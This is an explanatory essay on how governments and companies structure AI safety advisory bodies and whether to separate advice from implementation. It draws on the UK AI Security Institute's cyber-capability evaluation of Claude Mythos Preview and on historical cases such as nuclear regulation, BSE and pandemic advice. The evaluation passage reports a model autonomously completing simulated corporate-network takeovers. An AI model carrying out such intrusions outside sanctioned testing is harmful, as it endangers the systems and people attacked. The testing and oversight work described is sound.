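# Designing AI safety advisory bodies and governance offices, and separating advice from implementation

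## What AI safety advisory bodies and governance offices do

AI safety advisory bodies and governance offices help governments, international organisations and companies deal with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Most were set up in 2023 or later. Some test AI models, others write reports for ministers, and a few can order a company to change what it does. They concentrate on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on dangers such as cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, and autonomous systems that humans can no longer control.

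An advisory body assesses evidence or recommends action but cannot decide or enforce. A governance office is a standing, staffed body that makes, coordinates, applies or enforces rules on AI. Implementation means turning a decision into working rules, programmes, inspections or services, and the people who do this have an operational role.

Risk assessment and risk management are also separate tasks. Assessment establishes what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Management is deciding what to do about an assessed risk, which involves cost, law and values. For example, a scientist can measure how well a model breaks into computer networks, but that measurement doesn't determine how much money or inconvenience the public should bear to reduce the danger.

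### From a test result to a rule

Dealing with an AI risk requires six functions: assessing the risk, advising on a response, deciding which response to adopt, implementing the decision, enforcing it against those who ignore it, and reviewing whether it helped. Bodies often share a function, and one body can perform several. The UK's handling of AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2026 involved most of these functions.

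In April 2026, the US company Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, assessed it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the results on two kinds of task. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI had also built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that this would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

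The testers noted that their network had no active defenders and that the model paid no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so they could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. The model failed a separate simulation of industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so its skill with the industrial part is unknown. The tests may also have understated its ability, because its performance was still rising at the largest computing budget they allowed. A minister who is told only "three out of ten" would miss these parts of the assessment.

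AISI then advised organisations in general to install security updates, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep full logs. It also pointed them to a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency. Organisations don't have to follow this advice. Advice to a minister on the same finding would instead set out options (pay for better defences, make developers report incidents, restrict who may use such a model, or do nothing yet) and what each would cost.

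The decision is split among several parties. Anthropic chooses whether to release its model and to whom. AISI has no part in that choice. Ministers ruled out any responsibility for release decisions, and any role in labelling a system "safe", in the institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). A hospital chooses how to protect its own network. Ministers choose what to spend and which laws to propose, and on 12 October 2026 they announced measures against this kind of risk, though not necessarily because of that one test. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government will extend two pilots that use frontier AI for cyber defence. It has committed only to "explore" strengthening parts of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was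 already before Parliament, and to look at how to identify and report near misses.

Implementation has gone furthest in the pilots, which had already helped staff find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities across government systems. For the other measures, the Cabinet Office promised to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to deliver them. The operators' involvement matters a good deal because a reporting rule that hospital IT staff cannot follow during an attack will produce few reports.

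The UK government's package lacks enforcement. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objects that the package contains no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She adds that even incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services, who are the victims of an attack, and not to the companies whose models carried it out. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that the government will legislate wherever necessary, so it may add enforcement later, but it had not done so as of October 2026.

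Reviewers would count incidents, check whether repaired systems stay repaired, and test again. Some of this is under way. AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models by October, and its staff had said after the Mythos Preview test that future simulations would include active monitoring and real-time response to attacks. Any near-miss reports would add evidence from outside the laboratory. The reviewers then use what they learn in the next assessment.

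### Where advice shades into implementation

Formally, advice differs from an order in that the recipient may refuse it. Much of what AI safety advisory bodies and governance offices produce is not quite advice and not quite an order.

Standards are the clearest case. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) separates developing a standard, which means identifying good practice and writing it up, from setting one, which means turning the guidelines into actionable and often enforceable rules. The European Union's codes of practice for AI models fall between the two. They are not legally binding, but a company that follows a code is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act, while one that doesn't has to prove compliance by other, more burdensome means. Whoever drafts the code therefore decides what most companies will find easiest to do.

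Guidance can also have wide influence without legal force. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework for managing AI risks in 2023, and Japan then aligned its own AI guidelines for business with it, as Araujo and colleagues report. The NIST framework is public, but in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models and then did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An unpublished framework can influence the companies that receive it without anyone else knowing what they are expected to do.

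According to Araujo and colleagues, a good evaluation leads to an action fixed in advance for a pass or a fail. If a company has promised to hold back any model above a certain score, the tester who reports the score comes close to making the release decision, although the company made the promise and could break it. It also matters that the tester belongs to the state, since companies may give a government institute access to their models partly because they expect stricter rules if they refuse.

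Advisers get drawn into operational work too. In the UK institute's 2023 founding paper, ministers wrote that it would "not determine government regulation", but that it would build tools for regulation, possibly including ways to verify that companies comply. By October 2026 the institute had also taken on work much closer to implementation than measuring models. It was working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision.

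A body can be classed as advisory if someone else can lawfully reject its output. This test sorts bodies well enough, but it is a poor guide to how much influence they have. Anyone designing an advisory body should therefore list who is likely to treat each of its outputs as an instruction.

### Five kinds of body

Designers can combine the functions in many ways. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) listed eight functions that international institutions might perform, from safety research to monitoring compliance, and grouped them into four possible institutions. Their proposed Commission on Frontier AI would mainly build expert agreement on opportunities and risks. Their Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help put them into practice and perhaps check compliance. They accepted that other groupings might work better. Existing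 national and international bodies fall roughly into five kinds, according to what they are allowed to do.

A technical institute tests models and researches their risks. One example is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which its website describes as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

A regulator applies binding rules and can act against those who break them. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act. In 2024, the think tank CFG compared six bodies in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, and only the EU AI Office had regulatory powers.

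An outside panel is a group of experts who write an assessment or recommendations while keeping their own jobs. Governments agreed at a 2023 summit to produce a report on the state of the science, and the UK then commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, to chair the academics writing it. Their task was to summarise existing research without recommending policy. The UK's technical institute provided the panel's secretariat.

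Committees of ministers or officials exist mainly to coordinate. Their members may hold considerable power in their own departments or countries even when the committee has none. For example, the AI Act establishes a European Artificial Intelligence Board, with one representative from each member state, to advise and assist the Commission and the national governments.

A company body reviews its own company's models. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, the company's Safety Advisory Group advises leadership on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and leadership may accept or reject the group's recommendation.

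| Kind of body | Example | Legal basis | Must anyone act on its output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical institute | AISI (UK) | None in statute; a directorate of a ministry | No |
| Regulator | EU AI Office | EU AI Act; the office is part of the European Commission | Yes, when it enforces the Act; its codes of practice are voluntary |
| Outside panel | Writing group for the 2023 summit's science report | None in statute; a commission from the UK government | No; the report makes no policy recommendations |
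| Committee of ministers or officials | European Artificial Intelligence Board | EU AI Act | No |
| Company body | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company policy | No; the leadership may reject its recommendations |

A body's legal basis is not a reliable guide to its power. The European board was created by statute but cannot compel anyone. AISI has no statute of its own, yet ITPro reports that it "once again" has access to major US models before their release. "Once again" suggests that the access had lapsed for a time, which is a risk for any body that depends on goodwill.

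### How the AI bodies arose

The technical institutes began with a British taskforce. The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In her foreword to the founding paper, Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, compared the release of ChatGPT to the shock of Sputnik. The United States also announced an institute that November and housed it in NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. Japan followed in February 2024.

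Araujo and colleagues call these three government bodies, all built around technical staff, the "first wave". Each had a mandate (the written statement of a body's tasks, powers and limits) confined to the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers. Their main work was testing, but they also did research, worked on standards, and cooperated with companies and other governments. By October 2024, seven jurisdictions had a similar body, counting the EU AI Office, which had a much broader mandate.

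The study argues that being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate access to models and to sensitive official information. Staying small and specialised let them move quickly and hire well-known researchers. Having no regulatory powers spared them procedural burdens and political fights, and the study suggests that most countries would do better to keep their institutes non-regulatory. This reasoning is sensible, but the institutes had very little track record to test it against. The oldest was less than a year old, and only the British one had published significant evaluation work. Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development of its own. The study also records criticisms that the institutes specialised too narrowly, duplicated existing standards bodies and were close enough to industry to put their impartiality in question.

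The UK and US institutes have since diverged. The UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US body changed its name twice, and by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

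## Deciding how far to separate advice from implementation

Governments separate advice from implementation to different degrees. At one end, the same officials recommend a policy and then run it. At the other, academics who keep their own jobs give the advice and never see the policy carried out. The table gives five steps on this scale and the terms that usually go with each. Some bodies depart from these terms, and a designer can often change one, such as the right to publish, without moving the body to another step.

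| Arrangement | Who sets the questions | Who pays | Who may publish | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same people advise and implement | The programme's managers | The programme | The managers, if they choose | Any check on the programme, since staff judge their own work |
| Separate teams under one head | The shared head | The shared head, from one budget | The shared head | Candour about anything that embarrasses the head |
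| Separate organisations in one ministry | The minister, with some choice left to the advisers | The ministry | The advisers, often after the ministry has seen the text | Daily contact with delivery staff |
| Independent statutory body | The body itself, plus any requests the law allows | The legislature, or a levy on industry | The body, by legal right | Speed, early sight of ministers' plans, and the freedom to change the mandate quickly |
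| Unpaid outsiders | Whoever commissions them | Their employers pay their salaries; the government pays for support staff | The outsiders, if their terms allow it | Time, continuity, access to secrets, and knowledge of delivery |

US chemical regulators have tried most of these arrangements. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book, examined how four agencies had assessed substances that might cause cancer. Its third chapter, *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, contains the case histories. At the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, one directorate both assessed risks and drafted the rules. OSHA tried to split its work on carcinogens between two offices, but had so few staff that the same people did both jobs. A new AI office with a dozen employees would probably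 have the same problem. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its food-risk assessors their own office within the bureau that wrote the rules. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a research office prepared assessments for regulatory offices that reported to other senior officials.

Outsiders can be useful even if they do only part of the job. A 1981 law required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to consult seven scientists before it regulated a product suspected of causing cancer. The commission chose them from 21 people nominated by the president of the National Academy of Sciences, and none could work for the government or have financial ties to manufacturers or sellers. At the European Commission, academies first review the evidence, in reports such as SAPEA's *Making sense of science for policy under conditions of complexity and uncertainty* (2019), and a group of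 chief scientific advisers then draws on the review to write its opinion.

An advisory body that is far removed from implementation may still lack independence. For example, a ministry that commissions advice from unpaid professors normally picks the question and supplies the support staff. The National Academies chapter points out that a panel may rely so heavily on an agency's preliminary analysis that it ends up reviewing the agency's work. A statutory body that chooses its own questions can be more independent than such a panel.

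### Why separation should improve advice

Separating advice from implementation can replace one bias with another. Officials who have spent two years building a programme have reasons to conclude that it works. An outside adviser has less to defend if they have no programme of their own, but they often do. For example, an institute that tests AI models for cyber risk has an interest in cyber risk staying a priority, because its budget depends on that.

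Advisers can also be franker when the people they criticise don't control their pay or promotion, but they still need somewhere to take unwelcome findings. Housing an institute separately won't help much if the minister it criticises sets its budget and clears its reports. Officials may also stop sharing their plans with advisers who could criticise them in public, and those advisers may then no longer understand the policy well enough to advise on it.

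A separate body can specialise by hiring people who only test models and have no part in the daily business of a ministry. This works if there are enough experts to staff both it and the regulator. Critics of separation told the Red Book's committee that a regulator would still need scientists from many disciplines to interpret the outside body's assessments and use them correctly. Frontier AI has few experts, so the two organisations would be competing for them.

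Public trust is the hardest of these benefits to secure by design. In 1975 the FDA created public boards of inquiry, in which three independent scientists would hear a dispute and reach a preliminary decision. By the time of the Red Book it had used the procedure once, for the sweetener aspartame. The parties argued at length about who should sit on the board and whether the members were objective, and the process took more than a year. The board concluded that the FDA should not approve aspartame, and the commissioner overruled it. The members' formal independence clearly did not settle the argument, though one trial can't show that such boards always fail.

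### Why separation can make advice less practical

The FDA commissioner questioned the aspartame board's science and corrected its reading of the legal test for approving a food additive. Outside experts often don't know what the law permits or how many inspectors an agency has. This matters much more when they recommend action than when they only measure something, and a panel that lacks legal knowledge can get help from a lawyer.

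The people who run a policy find out quickly which parts don't work, while advisers in a separate office find out late or never. Putting the two groups together helps only if the staff running the policy notice problems and feel able to report them. If staff hide bad news from their managers, advisers in the same ministry won't hear it either.

Separation can also leave nobody responsible for the result. Congress expected OSHA to base its workplace limits on criteria from a separate research institute, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). OSHA began to do its own assessments after its scientific staff had improved and a court had told it to review all the supporting studies itself. An agency that has to defend a decision in court will want to check the evidence behind it.

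Responsibility is even harder to assign after a disaster. Brandmayr (2020), in *When Boundary Organisations Fail*, examines the dispute over scientists' advice before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy. He finds that when decisions based on scientific advice turn out badly, scientists deny responsibility by distancing themselves from policymaking, and victims contest the denial. The risk of such a dispute is greatest where no one has written down who decides, and it is lower if a named official must accept or reject the advice and give reasons.

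### The Red Book and its successor

The Red Book argued against moving risk assessors into an organisation of their own, though some readers have taken it as a case for doing so. Congress requested the study when critics feared that policy was distorting the science. One bill would have created a council of 15 full-time scientists whose rulings would bind the agencies. An industry group wanted a part-time panel whose findings an agency could rebut.

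The committee agreed with both camps that regulators should maintain "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing a risk and choosing what to do about it. But it judged that moving assessment to an organisation outside the regulatory agencies was "not appropriate". It did not say how far an agency should separate its own offices, because its review could not determine how much separation was best.

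One of the committee's reasons was that assessors in another organisation work to their own priorities, so their reports may arrive late or address a different question. The committee had seen this happen with NIOSH and the National Research Council itself.

The other reason was that assessment already contains policy choices. If a chemical causes tumours in animals at high doses, an assessor has to choose a formula to estimate the danger to people at low doses, and the data may not show which formula is right. A cautious assessor will pick one that gives a higher estimate of the risk. The Red Book called such choices "risk assessment policy", and it warned that moving them elsewhere would only create another organisation that had to answer for them politically. AI testers face the same problem when a model is still improving at the end of a test, as Claude Mythos Preview was. Their estimate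 of how much further it might improve depends partly on how cautious they decide to be.

The committee preferred procedural changes. It said agencies should decide in advance how they will handle common gaps in the data, explain their choices in a written assessment, and have independent scientists review that assessment before they announce what they intend to do. An AI institute could adopt all of this without a new statute. It could, for example, publish a rule on how it reports a score that is still rising.

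The Red Book had little evidence on structure. The agencies differed in so many ways that the committee called its predictions "unavoidably judgmental", and it relied heavily on its members' experience. It found no clear advantage for any structure, but this does not show that structure makes no difference.

The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2008) kept the conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management but changed the order of work. Traditionally, the EPA noticed a possible hazard and asked how likely and how serious the harm was. The new framework starts with what could be done about the hazard and what officials would need to know to choose between the options. The assessors begin only after that. When they finish, officials check whether the results help distinguish the options, and more work follows if they don't. Decision-makers and other interested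 parties take part throughout, but the assessors keep their own technical standards, and managers' preferences must not influence the results.

According to this later committee, people misinterpreted the Red Book as saying that assessors should be shielded from the decision. In *Distortions of the 'Mis-Read' Book*, a member of the 1983 committee also complains that the book was misread.

Delay was part of the case for change. The National Research Council reported that many EPA assessments were taking 10 to 20 years, and one on formaldehyde, begun in 1997, was not due to finish until 2010. The causes included scientific controversy, uncertain data and political priorities, so these delays don't prove that separation was at fault. Still, assessors who don't know what decision their work will inform can't easily tell when they have done enough.

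The same applies to AI tests. Ministers considering whether to limit a model to approved users need to know how much it would help a novice compared with a skilled attacker. If they are considering paying for better defences, they need to know which defences would stop it. Ministers can't learn either from Mythos Preview's success rate against an undefended network. Framing the question together does let officials steer the answer by leaving an awkward option off the list. The 2008 framework guards against this by calling for a wide range of options, which in most cases includes doing nothing.

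### Advisers as policymakers

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of how governments use science, goes further than either committee. Her *Expertise and Regulatory Science* sums up a central claim of her book *The Fifth Branch* (1990), that people draw the boundary between science and policy as they give advice, rather than starting with a fixed one. When a committee calls one question "scientific" and another "for ministers", it is allocating power. In *Watching the Watchers* (2013), she wrote that on difficult policy questions advisers can offer "at best educated guesses and reasoned judgments".

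A designer therefore can't settle the boundary once with an organisation chart. Advisers will have to draw it again in each report, and someone should record where they drew it and why. The argument has limits, though, because the number of times a model completed a test isn't open to negotiation in the way that an acceptable level of risk is.

Political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. offered a more practical way to sort advisers in *The Honest Broker* (2007), which describes four roles. A pure scientist publishes findings, such as how well a model can hack, and leaves officials to use them. A science arbiter answers officials' factual questions. An issue advocate argues for one course, such as restricting the model's release. An honest broker sets out the range of options and what each would involve, and leaves the choice to others.

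Pielke thought the roles of pure scientist and science arbiter suit problems where people share goals and the facts are fairly certain. Where values clash and the facts are unclear, as is often the case with frontier AI, he expected advisers to choose openly between advocacy and brokering. He warned against "stealth issue advocacy", where advisers present a political preference as a scientific result.

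These roles call for different distances from government. A pure scientist can work far from it, but an arbiter needs regular contact with the people asking the questions. A broker also needs to know about delivery to avoid listing options that nobody could carry out. No design can entirely remove the tension between neutrality and usefulness. *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021) argues that people expect advisory committees to be both, but that useful advice needs judgements about values and goals. In a discussion recorded by the European Environment Agency, participants disagreed about whether assessment reports should recommend action. One suggested compromise was to assess the options already under consideration.

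### The operational disconnect

The main objection to separation comes from *The Blunders of Our Governments* (2013) by Anthony King and Ivor Crewe, two British political scientists. They studied a dozen failures under prime ministers from Margaret Thatcher to Gordon Brown, including the poll tax, the mis-selling of private pensions and the botched introduction of tax credits (Crewe, *Ten ways to wreck a country*, 2023). They wrote that no feature of these cases was more prominent than "the divorce between those who make policies and those charged with implementing them" (quoted in Civil Service Quarterly, *The Blunders*, 2014), which they called "operational disconnect". Many of the policymakers thought the hard part was over once they had decided on a policy. The Law Gazette reports that senior Treasury officials had difficulty seeing the tax credit scheme as people on benefits would.

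The structure of government may have contributed to the problem. In *Blunders and Operational Disconnect*, a blog post about King and Crewe's book, Powney (2015) says that they linked the problem to the "Next Steps" reforms, which moved the running of services from ministries into separate agencies.

The objection is serious, but it doesn't transfer directly to AI advisers. King and Crewe were writing about people who made policy, which an institute that only tests models doesn't do. The objection applies most strongly to advisers who recommend programmes or draft rules. King and Crewe also chose their cases because they were failures, so the book can't show how often separated arrangements succeed. They found other causes besides disconnect. The Law Gazette mentions short-term thinking, rapid turnover of ministers and officials, and too little deliberation.

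Those who want to keep advisers separate have several replies, all of which try to restore contact without giving up independence. *Boundary Organizations*, by Lemos and Kirchhoff, describes a similar way to connect science and decision-making while protecting each from domination by the other.

The advisory body can take secondees, staff on temporary loan from the organisations that will deliver the policy. For example, a hospital security manager could tell an AI institute within an afternoon whether her team could file an incident report during an attack. But she may hesitate to criticise the employer she will return to, and her knowledge will become outdated if she stays for years.

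Joint framing, as in *Science and Decisions*, involves delivery staff before the work starts. It takes a few meetings, and the assessors still decide the findings. It won't reveal problems that appear only when someone tries to write the rule, so the delivery staff also need to see a draft.

Delivery staff can also sit on the panel, but OSHA's experience suggests some caution. The agency chose committee members partly to represent interested groups, and their reviews of risk assessments usually turned into policy debates. The Red Book gives priority to scientific competence when a panel reviews science. An AI panel could let operators judge whether a recommendation is workable but give them no vote on what the tests found.

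### A procedure for choosing

The decision is easier to make for each output than for a whole body, since test scores and draft rules can need different treatment.

1. Ask who would suffer from an unwelcome finding. If it would hurt the people producing the finding, or their head, give the work to a separate organisation that can publish without permission. Secondees and joint meetings don't remove a conflict of interest, so this is the strongest reason to separate.
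2. Ask how soon officials need an answer. If they have days, keep the advisers close and let outsiders review the work afterwards. The Red Book's committee made a similar exception for emergency action against pesticides.
3. Count the people who can do the technical work. In a new field there may be too few for two teams, which favours a single team. New fields also leave more to judgement, so that team needs outside reviewers.
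4. Ask how far a good answer depends on knowing how delivery works. Measuring a model needs little of this knowledge. Designing an inspection regime needs a great deal, and the people who will run it should help to write it.

These answers will sometimes disagree, most often because a task involves a conflict of interest but also needs people who know how delivery works. In that case, it makes sense to split the task. For the near-miss reports that UK ministers are considering, a separate technical team could establish what happened in past incidents and publish its findings. Hospital IT staff, regulators and AI developers could then work out what to report and how quickly, but could not change the findings.

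If the case for separation is still doubtful, the designer should start with less of it. A ministry can add outside reviewers in a few weeks, but creating or abolishing an independent statutory body requires legislation.

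## Testing the case for separation against other fields

Governments have split and joined advice and implementation for decades in nuclear power, food safety, public health and ordinary public services. Some of the best-known splits separated other functions, so it's worth checking what each one separated before copying it for AI.

### Nuclear power

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety, which gave it a reason to approve reactors it wanted built. For over a decade, it tried to separate the two jobs within the agency. In 1961 it divided them between a general manager and a director of regulation, and in 1963 it moved them to different sites, but both officials still answered to the same commissioners. By 1973 the AEC had lost much of its standing with Congress and the public, and it asked for a legal split.

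President Gerald Ford signed the split into law on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies opened the following January, as Wellock and Boyle recount in *Atomic Fission* (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over developing the technology and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

Safety was only one of the motives for splitting the AEC. A US Senate committee explained that the bill would also bring scattered federal energy research into a single agency. The regulator became independent, but the AEC's national laboratories and extensive technical staff went to the new research agency, which also took over the AEC's promotional role. A government that moved its AI testers out of a ministry that tries to attract AI investment would have to decide who keeps the researchers and the computing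 power.

It's hard to say whether the split made reactors safer. The NRC was the regulator when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, but nobody can know whether the AEC would have prevented the accident.

The 1974 law split promotion from regulation, but both new agencies made decisions and carried them out, so it did not separate advice from implementation. The law is a good precedent for removing a conflict of interest, but it gives no reason to put a regulator's experts in one organisation and its inspectors in another.

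The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a better test of how to arrange advice. The AEC formed it in 1953 by merging two earlier committees, and Congress made it a statutory committee in 1957. The same law required a public hearing on each reactor case and made the committee's reports public, according to the NRC. Under federal rules in the eCFR's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, it has at most 15 members, reviews applications to build and operate reactors, and may examine some safety questions on its own initiative.

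The committee is independent of the NRC's staff and reports directly to the commissioners, who appoint its members. The commissioners therefore get a second opinion from people who didn't prepare the case for a licence. An AI regulator could do the same with a small panel that reviews its staff's findings on each major model.

Congress moved the committee intact from the AEC to the NRC in 1974. By then the committee had been the AEC's statutory adviser, with public reports, for 17 years, and lawmakers still thought the AEC's regulation needed upgrading. Independent advice evidently wasn't enough to make up for the AEC's double role.

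The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), which favours nuclear power, urged the commissioners to evaluate the committee's reviews systematically and see whether they fit what Congress now expects of licensing. It also wanted the commissioners to engage more with the committee, so part of its complaint was that the two were too distant. In May 2025 an executive order went further and directed the NRC to cut the committee's functions to the minimum the law requires. The committee kept its reviews of new reactors and proposed safety standards because the statute requires them, but its other work had no such protection.

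### Mad cow disease

BSE, or mad cow disease, spread among British cattle through feed that contained animal remains, and people who ate infected beef could develop a fatal human form of the disease. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food led the response, with advice from the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), a body of independent scientists that also advised the Department of Health. The BSE Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips, began in January 1998 and took almost three years.

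One of its findings shows how separated advice can fail. The spinal cord of an infected animal is highly infectious, so it mattered whether slaughterhouses removed all of it. SEAC's members had watched a demonstration at a slaughterhouse and believed that clean removal was easy. They thought no contamination was occurring, so they advised that no further action against it was needed. Ministry officials knew that some contamination was occurring and took the advice to mean that it was harmless. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* describes the exchange.

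SEAC was independent, as intended, but that did not prevent the mistake. It needed someone who knew how slaughterhouses worked on an ordinary day, or a rule requiring advisers to write down their factual assumptions. An AI panel that has seen a company demonstrate its safeguards could make the same mistake about how those safeguards work in daily use.

The separation also failed in the other direction. The BSE Inquiry found that ministers brought SEAC into almost every decision on BSE, which its members had not expected and to some extent did not want. It concluded that ministers should not normally ask a committee which option to adopt when the choice depends on matters outside its expertise. SEAC's members could judge how infectious a tissue was, for example, but they had no special knowledge of what a ban would cost or whether inspectors could enforce it. The inquiry offered this as a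 lesson for the future, not as a criticism of individuals.

People disagree about how much the ministry's ties to farming mattered. Sir Richard Southwood, who chaired the first independent working party on BSE in 1988, thought the ministry was too soft on industry and read scientific advice too optimistically. In *'Too secret...too late'*, he recalls that the first ban on animal remains in cattle food was for only six months and that his committee had to press for an indefinite one. The inquiry took a more lenient view of the ministry. Southwood was close to the events, but his own committee's work was in question, so his account calls for some caution.

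### Two remedies for the same scandal

The UK and the European Union both reorganised food safety after the BSE crisis but chose different structures. The UK's Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000, about six months before the BSE inquiry reported. It took over food safety from the farm ministry but kept advice and enforcement together. The European Food Safety Authority, created in 2002, assesses risks and gives scientific opinions, while the European Commission and the member states decide what to do.

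The British design removes the conflict between promoting farming and protecting consumers. It also lets advisers learn from inspectors. An inspector who visited slaughterhouses every week could have corrected SEAC's belief about spinal cords. But the agency may have to judge its own inspections, and if meat controls are failing, its advisers have to criticise people who work for the same board.

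The European design addresses another weakness, political or national influence over the assessment. Just Food's *UK caused BSE fiasco says EU parliament*, a comment piece that draws on a European Parliament inquiry, reports that five of the nine members of the EU's veterinary committee were British during the crisis, and that the chairman usually was too. They were there because Britain had the most experience of the disease, but it also had the most to lose from restrictions on beef. A standing authority with its own staff can reduce that influence, but its assessors depend on national authorities to tell them what happens in slaughterhouses.

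| | Food Standards Agency | European Food Safety Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Main separation | Food safety from the farm ministry | Assessment from decisions |
| Advice and enforcement | In the same agency | In different bodies |
| Conflict it reduces | Protecting farmers at consumers' expense | Steering the science towards a preferred decision |
| Risk that remains | Advisers judging their colleagues' enforcement | Advisers misunderstanding conditions on the ground |

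The two agencies cover different territories, and both began work after governments had already tightened controls on BSE, so it would be a mistake to rank them by the number of food scandals that followed. The trade publication Just Food wrote soon after the inquiry that the British agency was giving independent and straightforward advice that had not been available before. This was an early press judgement and did not measure food safety.

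A new structure also didn't fix the way officials chose experts. According to The Scientist's *BSE inquiry out in the open*, none of the four members of the 1988 Southwood working party had active research experience of diseases like BSE. During the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a member of the BSE Inquiry, complained in The Independent's *Whitehall 'failed to learn from BSE crisis'* that several epidemiologists had simply met the head of the new Food Standards Agency and "gathered a few names". He said he saw no effort to find the best people.

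### Pandemic advice

The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) comes closest of these cases to cleanly separating advice from implementation. It brings together experts from universities, industry and government during a civil emergency, and it does not make or deliver policy. It met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed. Most were unpaid and did the work on top of their ordinary jobs.

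Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, examined SAGE in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), her report on how the UK's governments made decisions. She found that SAGE had worked well and did not need fundamental change. A submission to the inquiry had argued that nobody had presented a convincing alternative (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). That may be true, but the inquiry could only observe the system the UK had, and the particular problems it found are more useful to a designer than its overall verdict.

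The scientists often didn't know what the government was trying to achieve. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist, told the inquiry that SAGE's modelling group was slow to model lockdowns in detail in early March 2020. "It was not clear to me that such radical measures were politically acceptable," he said. The modellers made a political judgement by guessing, even though distance from ministers is supposed to keep politics out of the science. As a result, ministers had less analysis of lockdowns.

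Ministers also asked some questions that were too vague to answer and others that required more detail than the data could support. Departments approached SAGE's subgroups directly, often with almost impossible deadlines. Christopher Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, thought a central team of senior scientists and policymakers should have sorted the requests from the start. An AI institute that serves several ministries would need a similar team, or at least one official who can refuse badly framed questions.

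SAGE received little information back from ministers. Its advice reached them through Whitty and Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who were both careful not to repeat ministers' private discussions to the group. Hallett accepted that this protected the advice from outside influence. But Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the behavioural science group, said it was "almost entirely a matter of guesswork" which decisions the advice had affected. Ministers also rarely questioned the other scientists directly.

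Officials could have told the scientists what became of their advice without letting ministers edit it. For example, they could have sent a short note after each decision saying which findings ministers had used and which they had set aside. Hallett recommended regular feedback from lead officials.

#### Contact with the people who deliver

When officials created the behavioural science group in February 2020, they left "communications" out of its title because they considered it an operational matter. Hallett thought they had misunderstood the boundary, because running a publicity campaign was the government's job but the behavioural science behind it belonged with the advisers. Teams in the Cabinet Office and Downing Street were working on the same subject, which sometimes led to fragmented advice for which nobody was clearly accountable.

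Public Health Scotland had too limited a part in forming the policies it had to put into practice. It wrote guidance after the government had settled a policy, then waited for ministers to approve the text. Hallett found that some guidance might have been out of date before it took effect. An AI regulator could have the same trouble with a technical rule if engineers see it only after ministers have announced it.

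The UK government improved contact between SAGE and officials during the pandemic without ending SAGE's independence. From December 2020, the leader of the Cabinet Office's Covid-19 Taskforce attended meetings of SAGE and its modelling group, which gave the scientists a better idea of which policies were conceivable. Two modellers also joined the taskforce as part-time secondees. The inquiry heard that the commissioning of advice improved over this period, but the taskforce had also introduced a better system for handling requests, so no one can say how much of the improvement came from the closer contact.

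Northern Ireland had too little separation at the top. Its Chief Medical Officer, Michael McBride, gave medical advice, was responsible for policy, sat on the health department's management board and had an operational role during the pandemic. McBride said his professional advice was independent, though he admitted to the inquiry that he seemed to be wearing "two hats". Hallett doubted that his advice could be free of the department's interests and recommended an independent advisory post with no managerial duties in the department.

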